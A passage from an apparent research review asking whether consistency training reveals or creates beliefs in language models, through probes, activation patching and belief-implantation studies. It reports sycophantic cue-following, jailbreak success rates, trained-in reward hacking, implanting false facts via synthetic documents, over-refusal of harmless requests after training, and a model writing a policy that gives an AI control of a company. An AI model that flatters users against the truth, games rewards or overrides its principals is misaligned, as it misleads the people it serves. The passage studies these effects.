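Pres and colleagues used $R^2$ to measure how well the model's stated biases matched its own flips. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the statements are no better than giving every coin the average bias. On the 40 trained coins, $R^2$ rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On ten coins whose biases the model had not been trained to state, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as high as in a model told the true biases of the other 90 coins. The statements also came closer to the true biases.

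The ten held-out coins are some of the best evidence for the revealing hypothesis. The model must have drawn on what it had learned by writing flips, because it was never told these coins' biases and a general rule such as "say 0.5" would not track the differences between them. Training let the model use that information in its statements as well. It is less clear that the information was already a belief. A person may say "actually" in one sentence out of five without having any opinion about how often they say it, then learn the rate by listening to recordings. Training on the coins could have turned a habit into a new belief about that habit in the same way.

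The other task concerned refusals. The researchers asked the same model to describe how it handles a type of request, such as requests involving discrimination, and then gave it requests of that type. Eight copies of the model, each with different ethical instructions, judged whether its response followed its stated rule. To test the rules afterwards, a Google model wrote new requests that would be refused under each rule. The original model refused 36% of these requests before explanation training and 92% after it, so its descriptions predicted its refusals much better.

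Behaviour training cut the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%. It also reduced the share of ordinary harmless requests the model answered from 99% to 90%. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two points of its original 62% whichever side the researchers trained.

Behaviour training and explanation training can remove the same inconsistency in very different ways. In one example, a user asks for help reading university applications and picking out minority candidates who might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The original model has a rule against discriminatory content but agrees to help, and none of the eight judges finds this consistent. After behaviour training, the model refuses. After explanation training, it still agrees to help, but its rule now covers only things like suicide instructions, recipes for illegal explosives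 and the home addresses of public figures. All eight judges find both outcomes consistent.

Neither of these two copies is evidence about whether the original model believed that it should not discriminate, because the researchers decided in advance whether training would change the rule or the behaviour. Explanation training changed the rule and kept the behaviour, which fits the view that the rule was only something the model said. Behaviour training kept the rule and changed the behaviour, which fits the view that the model held the rule but failed to apply it.

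The model's better predictions show that explanation training did at least improve its self-knowledge. But the judges may have been too lenient about individual rules. They were supposed to reject any rule on a different topic from the request, since it is easy to comply with a rule that doesn't cover the case. Yet in another example, the model wrote a policy giving an AI assistant final control over a company's priorities, and all eight judges accepted a rule about credit-card hacking, suicide methods and physical harm as consistent with that behavior.

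It is also doubtful that behaviour training made the model act on its stated rules. In a control, a model trained with judges who saw no rule did slightly better at refusing what its rule said it would refuse. After behaviour training, the Google model could also predict refusals more accurately without reading the rule, and reading it did not help. Pres and colleagues suggest that the original rules were so vague that training to satisfy them made the model more cautious in general. If so, the model acquired a new disposition but did not adopt a particular principle.

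In early attempts, the model tended to describe itself as following the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is so vague that almost any behaviour can satisfy it. The researchers avoided this by asking for concrete criteria for each type of request and by using judges with conflicting ethical views. The method still achieved little with another model, Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly every training request. Its rules scored well before training, because a model that rarely refuses rarely breaks a rule about what it is willing to do. Its behaviour also provided almost no basis for distinguishing a specific rule about refusals from a vague one during training.

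## What changes inside the network

The self-description experiments could not settle whether a model that refused more often had adopted a principle or just become more cautious. Recordings of the model's activations might help answer such questions. Researchers have compared activations before and after consistency training in only a few small models. They know much more about what ordinary fine-tuning does inside a network, but that work shows what fine-tuning can do, so it is only indirect evidence about consistency training.

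### How consistency training moves the activations

The most detailed direct evidence comes from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. The researchers trained four copies of Gemma 3 4B to resist suggested answers, using BCT, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT. They then gave the original model and the copies the same 300 multiple-choice questions, each with a wrong suggestion, and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. For each method, and for each place in the network, such as the output of the attention stage in layer 13, they averaged the change over $N$ prompts:

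$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left( a_{\text{trained}, i} - a_{\text{original}, i} \right)$$

Here $a_{\text{trained}, i}$ and $a_{\text{original}, i}$ are the activations of the trained copy and the original model on prompt $i$. The result is a direction that describes how training moved the activations at that place on average.

The directions for ACT, MLPCT and AttCT were similar, even though their losses compare different things (the residual stream, the MLP activations and the attention weights). Their average cosine was about 0.75 at the attention output of layer 13 and 0.79 at the MLP output, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. BCT's direction had a cosine near 0 with the other three at layer 13, and between −0.22 and −0.45 at the MLP output of layer 28, where it pointed partly the opposite way. A copy fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, with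 no consistency objective, did not share the common direction either.

The researchers conclude that the three methods that match internal activity share "a single linear pathway" through the residual stream, while BCT learns a distinct direction in the same stream. In one test of the pathway, they used a linear formula to predict the change at the MLP output of layer 13 from the change at the attention output just before it. The formula fitted the three methods well but explained only 20% of the variation in the control, a copy with ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is a little uneven because it used 96 examples from the three methods together and apparently 32 from the control.

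A second test is less informative than it looks because almost any direction should pass it. The researchers added a method's direction to the original model at one layer, which made the correct answer more or less likely, and recorded how the residual stream changed in later layers. They then repeated the run and subtracted that change at a single later layer, which almost completely removed the effect on the answer for all four methods. Later layers receive information from earlier ones only through the residual stream, so subtracting the whole change leaves the network running much as it would have without the added direction.

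The contrast with BCT also has a problem, because BCT did not work in this model. On MMLU questions, the biased reasoning rate was 52.0 points before BCT and 52.4 after it, compared with 0.1 after ACT. The researchers averaged the cosines over questions that the original model got wrong and at least one trained copy got right, and on most of these the BCT copy probably still followed the suggestion. Its distinct direction may therefore reflect failed training rather than a second way of resisting suggestions. Irpan and colleagues reported that BCT reduced sycophancy in the same model, so a fairer comparison would use a copy trained as theirs was.

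The shared direction may or may not be related to belief. The 300 questions cover unrelated subjects and have different correct answers, so averaging removes most of what is specific to any one of them and leaves a general change in how the network handles a suggestion. Training could also have strengthened the representation of each correct answer, but the average would not show it.

Another experiment did keep the questions separate. The researchers ran the ACT copy and the original model on the same question, and replaced the original's residual stream at the last token after layer 26 of 34 with the copy's. They used only questions on which training had changed the model's answer from the suggested one to the correct one. With the replacement, the original model answered 78% of these correctly. Replacements at early layers did little. So the state that ACT produces late in the network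 is enough to correct most of these answers, but by that layer it may already contain the chosen answer. If so, the experiment transferred the answer without showing what it was based on.

### What training the attention weights alone can change

MLPCT and AttCT freeze the MLP weights and train only a small add-on to each attention matrix. For sycophancy, the researchers trained on 4,000 prompts, using each once. The add-on has a rank of 8, so its changes to a matrix can vary in only eight independent ways, which would make it poorly suited to storing thousands of new opinions. Training also barely changed Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on clean MMLU questions, which was 58.4% before training, 58.4% after MLPCT and 59.0% after AttCT.

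This evidence favours the view that the training changes how the network uses information it already has, but it doesn't rule out new beliefs. Attention writes to the residual stream as well as selecting what to read, so new attention weights can add information directly. If a state counts as a belief because of what it does, whichever weights produce it, then freezing the MLPs cannot show whether the network has acquired a new belief.

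It is also unclear what AttCT fixes when it makes attention patterns match. Before developing the methods, the researchers tested whether jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the harmful request and towards the text wrapped around it. In three models, the wrapping did draw attention away, but about equally whether the model complied or refused, so this shift didn't determine the response. Switching off selected attention heads did reduce compliance, which suggests that the information the heads carry matters more than the overall share of attention that goes to the wrapping.

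None of these measurements shows whether the model represents an answer as true. The most direct test would be to fit a truth probe to a model and compare the probe's readings on clean and biasing prompts before and after consistency training. No published study appears to have done this. The closest available evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

### Negated statements and answers that ignore the truth

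In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Post-training is all the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. One task used 748 pairs of true and false geographic statements containing "not", such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. Laubrock asked each model whether a statement was true and subtracted the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". Laubrock also trained a truth probe on the activations at the last token.

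Both the answers and the probe receive a sensitivity score, $d'$:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\text{AUC})$$

Here $z$ converts the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random true statement above a random false one, into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and an AUC of 0.24, where the model usually scores the false statement higher, gives about −1. $d'$ doesn't depend on how readily a model says "True". With 748 pairs, its maximum is 4.54.

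| Model | Probe, pretrained | Answers, pretrained | Answers, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

In every pretrained model, the probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly. OLMo 2's answers reflected this information only weakly, with a $d'$ of 0.80, or an AUC of about 0.71. Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones, with an AUC of about 0.27. Supervised fine-tuning raised $d'$ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus. The pretrained Gemma models rarely gave either of the two requested answers, so their scores are less reliable.

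A constant bias toward "yes" or "no", the simplest kind of misreading, cannot explain Apertus's errors. Villuri and colleagues improved the answers of some small models by subtracting a constant from the margin between "yes" and "no". That correction would not have helped Apertus, because it shifts every statement's margin equally and cannot reverse their order.

Laubrock also trained a probe on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated ones. In the pretrained versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, this probe tended to misclassify the negated statements, with a $d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43. It apparently detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way had a $d'$ of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus.

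Herrmann and Levinstein found that truth probes fail on negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that this depends more on the model than on the probe. Laubrock's results support this, since the same method succeeded or failed depending on how much training the model had received. The results also complicate the claim that the model represented truth all along. Before fine-tuning, a probe made for negated statements could find the truth, but no single direction separated true from false for both affirmative and negated statements. Judged by coherence, fine-tuning made the model's representation of truth more like a belief, as well as correcting its answers.

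### Locating the repair

Laubrock used two methods to find where fine-tuning had changed the network. One of them, model stitching, joins the lower layers of either the pretrained or the fine-tuned version to the upper layers of the other. The lower layers process the prompt and pass their residual stream to the upper layers. This works because both versions started from the same weights. If the combined model answers as well as the fine-tuned one, the layers from the pretrained version did not need to change.

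Apertus has 32 layers. With the first 8 from the pretrained version and the rest from the fine-tuned one, the score on a sample of 300 pairs stayed at 4.15, the maximum. It fell to 1.33 with 12 pretrained layers and to −0.94 with 16, about as bad as the pretrained model. OLMo 2 also kept the repair with 8 pretrained layers and lost it with 16. Most of the weights that matter for the repair therefore lie in layers 9 to 16. Combined models sometimes did better or worse than both of the models they were made from, particularly on another task, so stitching shows which weights account for a difference but not exactly what they compute.

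Activation patching works on single parts of the prompt. Laubrock ran the fine-tuned model on a statement and stored its residual stream after a chosen layer. Laubrock then ran the pretrained model on the same prompt, replaced its activations at selected tokens after that layer with the stored ones, and let its remaining layers run. If the pretrained model scores 0.34, the fine-tuned one 3.09, and the patched one 2.59, the patch has transferred (2.59 − 0.34)/(3.09 − 0.34), or 82%, of the repair.

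Laubrock got those figures for OLMo 2 by replacing only the activations over the statement at layer 12. The pretrained model's upper layers used the new activations correctly, so they could already read a well-represented negation. From layer 20 onward, replacing the statement's activations had no effect. By then, the repair had moved to the tokens after the statement, which hold the instruction to answer.

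The activations over the statement transferred at most 23% of the repair in Apertus, 19% in Gemma 3 4B, and 45% in Gemma 3 12B. In Apertus, the activations after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10. One third of the way through Gemma 3 12B, activations over the question before the statement carried most of the repair. In all four models, the tokens after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onward.

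The prompt placed the question before the statement, so OLMo 2 might have learned to read the statement in light of the question. To test this, Laubrock put the statement first, so the model processed it before reaching the question. The activations over the statement still transferred 75% of OLMo 2's repair at layer 12.

Fine-tuning can have two different effects that look the same in the model's answers. In Apertus, it mostly changed how the answer draws on the statement, which is close to repairing the readout. In OLMo 2, it changed how the network represents a negated statement. The strict revealing hypothesis, under which the representation stays the same, therefore describes Apertus better than OLMo 2. Even so, it would be odd to say that OLMo 2 acquired a belief about where Bokaro is, because both models judged the plain statements almost perfectly before any fine-tuning. OLMo 2 gained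 a better way of combining such beliefs with "not".

Laubrock also tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Moving the last-token activations towards "true" or "false" shifted the fine-tuned models' answers the same way, and by more than control directions did. It had no reliable effect on the pretrained models. Laubrock treats this only as a consistency check, but it fits Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. The fine-tuned models' answers depended on the direction that separated true from false, and there is no good evidence that the pretrained models' answers did.

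### How a few labels set the direction

Laubrock found that post-training made the same six models worse at another judgment, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes could easily detect this information, but the models' answers hardly reflected it, and post-training lowered the answers' average $d'$ by 0.34. OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning data may explain why post-training affected the two judgments differently. Laubrock searched its roughly 940,000 conversations and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text.

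Laubrock tested whether such examples matter by fine-tuning the pretrained OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 added judgments about who wrote German news texts. The added judgments had correct labels in one version and random labels in another. The table gives the $d'$ of the answers.

| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
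| News like the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels helped the model judge articles and summaries from other sources, but it made the model's judgments of chat messages worse than chance. Some features that mark AI-written news are more common in chat messages written by people than in those written by AI. On the chats, the trained model's answers tracked the output of a probe for AI-written news that Laubrock had fitted to the original model (a rank correlation of 0.68, against 0.04 after training on random labels). Classifiers that only counted words or letter sequences predicted the answers less well. The fine-tuning had connected the model's answers to something the network already represented about news, and that connection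 persisted on chat messages, where it was misleading.

Probes on the text itself worked about as well after training as before. A probe could still identify the AI-written chats, with a $d'$ of 1.32, while the model's answers about them were worse than chance. The labels set the direction of the readout.

Consistency training usually has no labels, so BCT trains the model toward its own answers to clean prompts. If those answers are wrong in the same way under every wording, nothing in BCT corrects them. The pretrained Apertus model made this kind of error. It ranked false negated statements above true ones, and did so even more strongly when Laubrock put the statement before the question, so agreement between the two formats would not have revealed the error.

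A negation rule would have detected the error, because Apertus classified the plain statements correctly. If a developer held those answers fixed and trained the model to give the opposite answer to each negated version, the consistency loss would replace Laubrock's correct labels. The training would supply only the relation between the two answers, and the facts about Bokaro would come from what the model had already learned. Laubrock did not test this, but consistency training could plausibly reveal a belief this way without anyone labeling statements as true or false.

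### The stage at which models learn to follow cues

Supervised fine-tuning fixed OLMo 2's handling of negation, but it also appears to have taught the model to follow biasing cues. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of five models on seven of the cues from Chua and colleagues' tests. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly on the clean prompt but gave the suggested wrong answer on the biasing one.

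| Model | Flips, pretrained | Flips, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Four of the five pretrained models rarely followed a cue. The exception was Qwen2.5, perhaps because its developers used earlier assistant models to filter and write some of the pretraining text. A pretrained model could also have few flips because it answers fewer questions correctly in this format. For OLMo 2, counting only questions it got right on clean prompts controls for this, and its flip rate still rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during supervised fine-tuning. Later training stages changed the internal signs of cue-following very little.

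Gupta and colleagues averaged the last-token activations on biasing prompts separately for questions where the model flipped and questions where it resisted the cue, then subtracted the second average from the first. The resulting direction predicted flips on datasets not used to compute it, with average AUCs of 0.69 to 0.82 in the post-trained models.

The pretrained models changed their answers too rarely for the researchers to do the same calculation. The researchers instead gave them the same prompts and tested whether their activations distinguished the questions on which the post-trained version would flip. The activations were likely to differ somewhat even without a cue, because harder questions are easier to flip, so the researchers also ran the test without the cues. In the four models that rarely flipped, adding the cue raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09, except when the cue was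 a user's suggested answer, which raised it by 0.17. Pretrained models may therefore already register an explicit suggestion, and post-training may teach them to act on it.

Laubrock found related evidence by telling models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by $\ln 16$, or about 2.77, if a model combines the stated share with the evidence ideally. The log-odds rose by 0.18 to 1.40 in pretrained models and by 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six post-trained models. Laubrock speculates that these five treat the stated share less as evidence and more as a hint about the expected answer. Post-trained models also gave more extreme probabilities in general, which accounts for part of the difference.

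Gupta and colleagues then tested by steering whether their directions affect the answer. They subtracted the direction, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, from the last-token activations at every layer. For each model they chose a strength at which at least 90% of the answers that had resisted the cue stayed correct. The subtraction recovered between 7% (Llama) and 20% (Qwen2.5) of the flipped answers, while a random direction of the same strength recovered under 5%. For the recovered questions, the correct answer must still have been available in some form when the model followed the cue. For the other 80% or more, the result is inconclusive, because the correct answer might have been missing or the steering too crude to recover it.

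Different cues had partly different directions. In Llama, a cue's own direction corrected 29% of its flips, another cue's direction corrected 22% on average, and a random direction corrected 1%. These figures used a different strength from the main test. This overlap could help explain why BCT on suggested answers also weakened other cues, though less than the cue used in training. Chua and colleagues worked with GPT-3.5, whose activations are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its cues overlap similarly.

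All the prompts in Gupta and colleagues' study required a single-letter answer with no reasoning. In a pilot with step-by-step reasoning, the directions were much weaker and mostly unrelated to the single-letter ones. BCT trains on reasoning, so the account may not apply to it.

### Does consistency training undo what fine-tuning installed?

These results suggest that a pretrained model has the information needed to answer a question, that fine-tuning teaches it to give weight to what a user says, and that consistency training removes some of that weight. If so, consistency training would reveal a belief by undoing part of what fine-tuning taught. Gupta and colleagues' flips fit this account, since the model could always answer correctly when there was no cue.

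Training can stop a behaviour without undoing the change that caused it. A person who learned to defer to confident speakers might stop because that habit faded, or because they learned a second habit of discounting opinions. Only the first returns them to where they were. Similarly, a network could lose its cue direction, or keep it and gain another that cancels it in the trained situations. The second case is masking, which more easily explains why resistance weakened when Gupta, Zhang and Jin moved the cue.

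Comparing existing measurements could separate the two explanations. Gupta and colleagues identified a direction for following a cue, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports a direction for the change that consistency training produces. If the second were roughly the reverse of the first in the same model, that would support the view that consistency training undoes cue-following. Neither study makes this comparison. The copy given ordinary fine-tuning is no substitute for it, because that copy was already an assistant before the extra training.

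Consistency training also does not generally reverse earlier training. Africa and Mani trained reward hacking and sycophancy into models, then found that consistency training mostly weakened the reward hacking and mostly strengthened the sycophancy.

Returning a model completely to its pretrained state would not always be an improvement. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning made the model more suggestible but also much better at judging negated statements, so reversing the whole change would bring back its earlier errors along with its earlier resistance to suggestion. A pretrained model may also resist a suggestion only because it does not treat the text as a conversation in which someone is asking for its view. Laubrock cites work arguing that post-training retunes routing mechanisms formed in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning strengthened a cue-following mechanism that already existed, and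 consistency training could weaken it without removing it.

### What a truth probe cannot show

Extracting information from a network's activations with a probe does not show that the network believes it. Similarly, a photograph of a person's retina can reveal early damage from diabetes even if the person does not know they are ill.

In a close parallel, Laubrock's authorship task, probes on the activations distinguished AI-written chats from human ones with a median $d'$ of 1.35. A classifier that used only word counts reached 1.73, and a probe on the average of the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 1.48. The information was in the wording of the texts, so any system that takes in the words will carry it. Finding it in the model's activations is therefore no reason to say the model secretly believed that a certain message came from an AI.

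The wording of a statement about the world doesn't show whether it is true, so a successful probe shows that the model learned something in pretraining. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. In either case, the probe would be misleading after consistency training. For example, if a probe detects how well a statement fits with others, training that makes answers fit together could raise the probe's reading without making the model any more convinced that the statement is true.

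Probes fitted to ordinary facts may also miss the errors that consistency training targets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that such probes do little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies in post-trained Llama models. They do better in the pretrained versions, but their AUCs are still below 0.75. Post-training apparently separated the representation of sycophantic falsehoods from that of other falsehoods. If a probe outputs "true" while the model flatters a user, it could therefore be detecting a hidden belief or failing on this kind of sentence. A test of consistency training would need a probe that has also been checked on sycophantic answers.

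Probe readings from before and after training are also hard to compare. In Laubrock's training study, probes fitted to the original model kept working on the activations over the text but lost accuracy at the last token, where the answer forms. This happened even after training with random labels, which hardly changed the answers. A lower reading from an old probe may therefore only mean that training rearranged the last-token activations. Researchers would have to fit a new probe after training too, and compare the two at tokens before the answer. A probe's calibration can also shift. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that using a chat format instead of plain text changed the probe's offset but not its direction, so it reports the gap between readings rather than their absolute values.

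Steering and patching go further than probes because they test whether the activations affect the answer. Their results can still be ambiguous because, as Laubrock notes, a change along one direction can alter the output through an unintended route. More important for belief, most of these experiments look at a single answer. Researchers would come closer to testing for a belief if they altered one representation of MSG's safety and checked whether the model's recipes, advice and answers to all ten wordings changed together. They could do this on the same model before and after consistency training. If the alteration already changed the recipes before training but changed only some of the ten answers, the training would have extended an existing belief to more answers. If it had an effect only after training, the training would have created the belief or at least made it affect the model's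 output for the first time.

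## Comparison with training meant to implant facts or personas

Some fine-tuning is meant to change a model's beliefs. Researchers pick a claim that the model rejects or hasn't encountered, train the model on it, and test whether the model now treats it as fact. If it does, the training must have created the belief, because the claim came from the researchers. Models trained this way provide a standard for judging consistency training, but results from them are only indirect evidence about what consistency training does.

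### Training on documents from an invented world

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of invented texts written as if some claim were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true. In one, bakers cook cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A language model lists kinds of documents that might mention this, such as textbooks and news articles, then plans, writes and revises individual documents. The researchers fine-tune the target model, mainly Meta's assistant model Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long.

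A model trained only on synthetic documents tends to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in 40,000 ordinary web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a short tag, which they left out of the loss.

SDF uses the same objective as pretraining, so it has no term that rewards the model for agreeing with itself, and all the content comes from outside the model. BCT does reward this agreement, and it takes its content from the model's own answers.

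For comparison, the researchers tried to convey the same facts in two other ways. They had Anthropic's model Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. They also used AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights directly to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F.

### Testing how deep an implanted belief goes

To test whether a model uses an implanted fact in distantly related reasoning, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks that never mentioned the fact. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate takes several steps, one of which is that an oven's working temperature affects how long it lasts. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the implanted fact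 or the real one, and skipped ambiguous responses.

They then challenged the belief. In one test, a system prompt told the model that its latest training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, the model had to find the errors in a text that stated the implanted fact, or a second model argued against the fact for four turns.

Finally, they trained a truth probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. An implanted claim passed if the probe classified it as true and the real fact it replaced as false. In a stricter version, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones at once into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they did not implant. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. Because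 the training labels marked the implanted falsehoods as false, the probe could rely on any common difference between them and real knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false facts in four groups, which differed in how plausible a model would find them.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Use in distant reasoning | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's pretraining data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Used | Held | Missed all of them |
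| Event covered by that data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Used | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Used | Mostly held | Detected |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliable, especially in practical tasks | Some gave way | Detected |

The events in the top row are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers chose surprising real events and implanted versions in which those events never happened, but the untrained model already found many of these versions plausible.

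Beliefs in the blatant errors were brittle. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By comparison, extra reasoning did little to weaken belief in six facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length. Even when allowed to reason for up to 1,200 tokens and urged to look for contradictions, the model reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one response it mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

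Prompting did well on the distant reasoning tasks and on the ordinary truth probe, but the prompted model often stopped affirming the claim under pressure. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true even when the model's belief in it is shallow. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly every measure.

The stricter probe has the opposite weakness. The researchers found that one such probe had detected features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have relied on this difference. A model could believe a claim even if it represents the claim as something it learned from odd-sounding texts.

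The result of training to implant a claim depended strongly on how plausible the model rated the claim beforehand. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility as the probability the model gave to the false option in two-way questions. This probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. If consistency training follows a similar pattern, a model's existing leanings would limit what the training can establish.

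### Why agreement among the documents mattered

Slocum and colleagues also tested what makes SDF work. They began with documents that were vague about the claim, conflicted in places with the description of the invented world, and contained obvious signs of machine authorship, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them to improve one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with the description, or state its contents more directly, strengthened the belief considerably. Making them more realistic had much less effect. Replacing the people and institutions in them with famous ones, fictional ones or none at all made no difference.

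The coherence here is in the training text, so this does not clearly support the view that coherence creates belief. Each document repeats parts of one story, and the model learns that story. Consistency training provides no such story. A model that learns to give one answer to ten wordings of a question about MSG gets no new information about what else would be true if MSG were safe.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to consistency training. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions on the fact about as well as the others, but did much worse on the distant reasoning tasks. Training a model to answer paraphrased questions consistently seems even less likely to make it apply a fact widely,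 since the questions need not state the fact. The comparison is indirect, because Slocum and colleagues trained on statements and did not compare the models' answers with one another during training.

Even varied documents may not change a model's behaviour broadly. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted a model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related ones or its behaviour on practical tasks. Fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations did influence a practical task. The synthetic documents concerned contested social issues, whereas most of the facts in Slocum and colleagues' study were matters of record, which may explain part of the disagreement. BCT trains on conversations, so it could in principle affect practical tasks more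 easily than training on documents does.

Warning the model that the documents were false had surprisingly little effect. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a sentence stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, but this weakened only the blatantly false beliefs. However, when they trained on chats in which a system prompt told the model to pretend that the facts were true, the model did not believe them once the prompt was gone. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. This is a controlled example of what the imitating hypothesis describes, since the model learned to give the answers it was trained to give without believing them.

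### Playing a character and sharing its beliefs

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adapts two of these behavioural tests to models that play historical characters. Its main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 15 personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were generic figures, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, the researchers collected 120 claims that are false today but that the persona would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They matched these with 120 claims on similar topics that are also false but that the persona would have rejected.

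The researchers compared several kinds of training. In persona fine-tuning, the model learned from 300 questions answered in character. For character training, they wrote a short description of the character's voice and worldview and had another model write answers that followed it. They trained Llama to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones, then fine-tuned it on descriptions of itself written as the character. They also tested emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow harmful training can cause, by training on bad medical advice.

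For each trained model, the researchers fitted a truth probe and scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They measured how far training had moved the relevant false claims towards 1. To test behaviour, they inserted a claim into the conversation as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They counted how often the model defended the claim, and how often it reasoned from it when a later question depended on it.

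| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Defended under challenge | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model answered questions about its name, birthplace or occupation as the character 98% of the time. Yet the persona's false beliefs averaged only 0.43 on the probe's scale, compared with 0.86 for claims that were both true and accepted at the time. When challenged, the model often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character. It defended the persona's true beliefs 65% of the time, so it was not just giving way whenever someone objected.

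The figures for emergent misalignment cover different sets of claims. The 0.28 comes from claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible for them, while the 56% and 82% cover 390 claims in 13 categories, some of them neutral. The model defended misaligned falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%), which the researchers take as evidence that it was not merely refusing to back down. But this pattern would be odd if the model believed the falsehoods, because people usually defend plain facts at least as firmly as controversial claims. A new habit of being provocative on certain topics would also produce the pattern.

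Character training is harder to classify. The paper describes 0.124 both as a rise in the probe score and as the difference at layer 30 between claims the persona accepted and claims it rejected. At layer 56, that difference is 0.201. On either reading, character training raised the probe score more than persona fine-tuning did. Besides defending old errors, the trained model denied modern truths that the persona could not have accepted. It did so 37.5 points more often than the original model. The effects were weaker on a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, which defended 42% of claims and used 54% in later reasoning.

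Two models can sound equally like Darwin but differ greatly in how they treat his mistakes. The researchers suggest that persona fine-tuning mostly brings out a character the model could already play, whereas emergent misalignment changes the model's view of the world.

### Use in distant reasoning after consistency training

A model usually fails these tests on an implanted claim before training. It may already pass them on a claim that consistency training later settles, so researchers have to run the tests both before and after consistency training.

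It would also help to include questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong. If a model comes to say that MSG is safe, it could pass a test of belief without the training, because common sense and most of its pretraining text already support that answer. If it comes to say that MSG is dangerous and then plans a restaurant's kitchen accordingly, the training is much more likely to be the cause.

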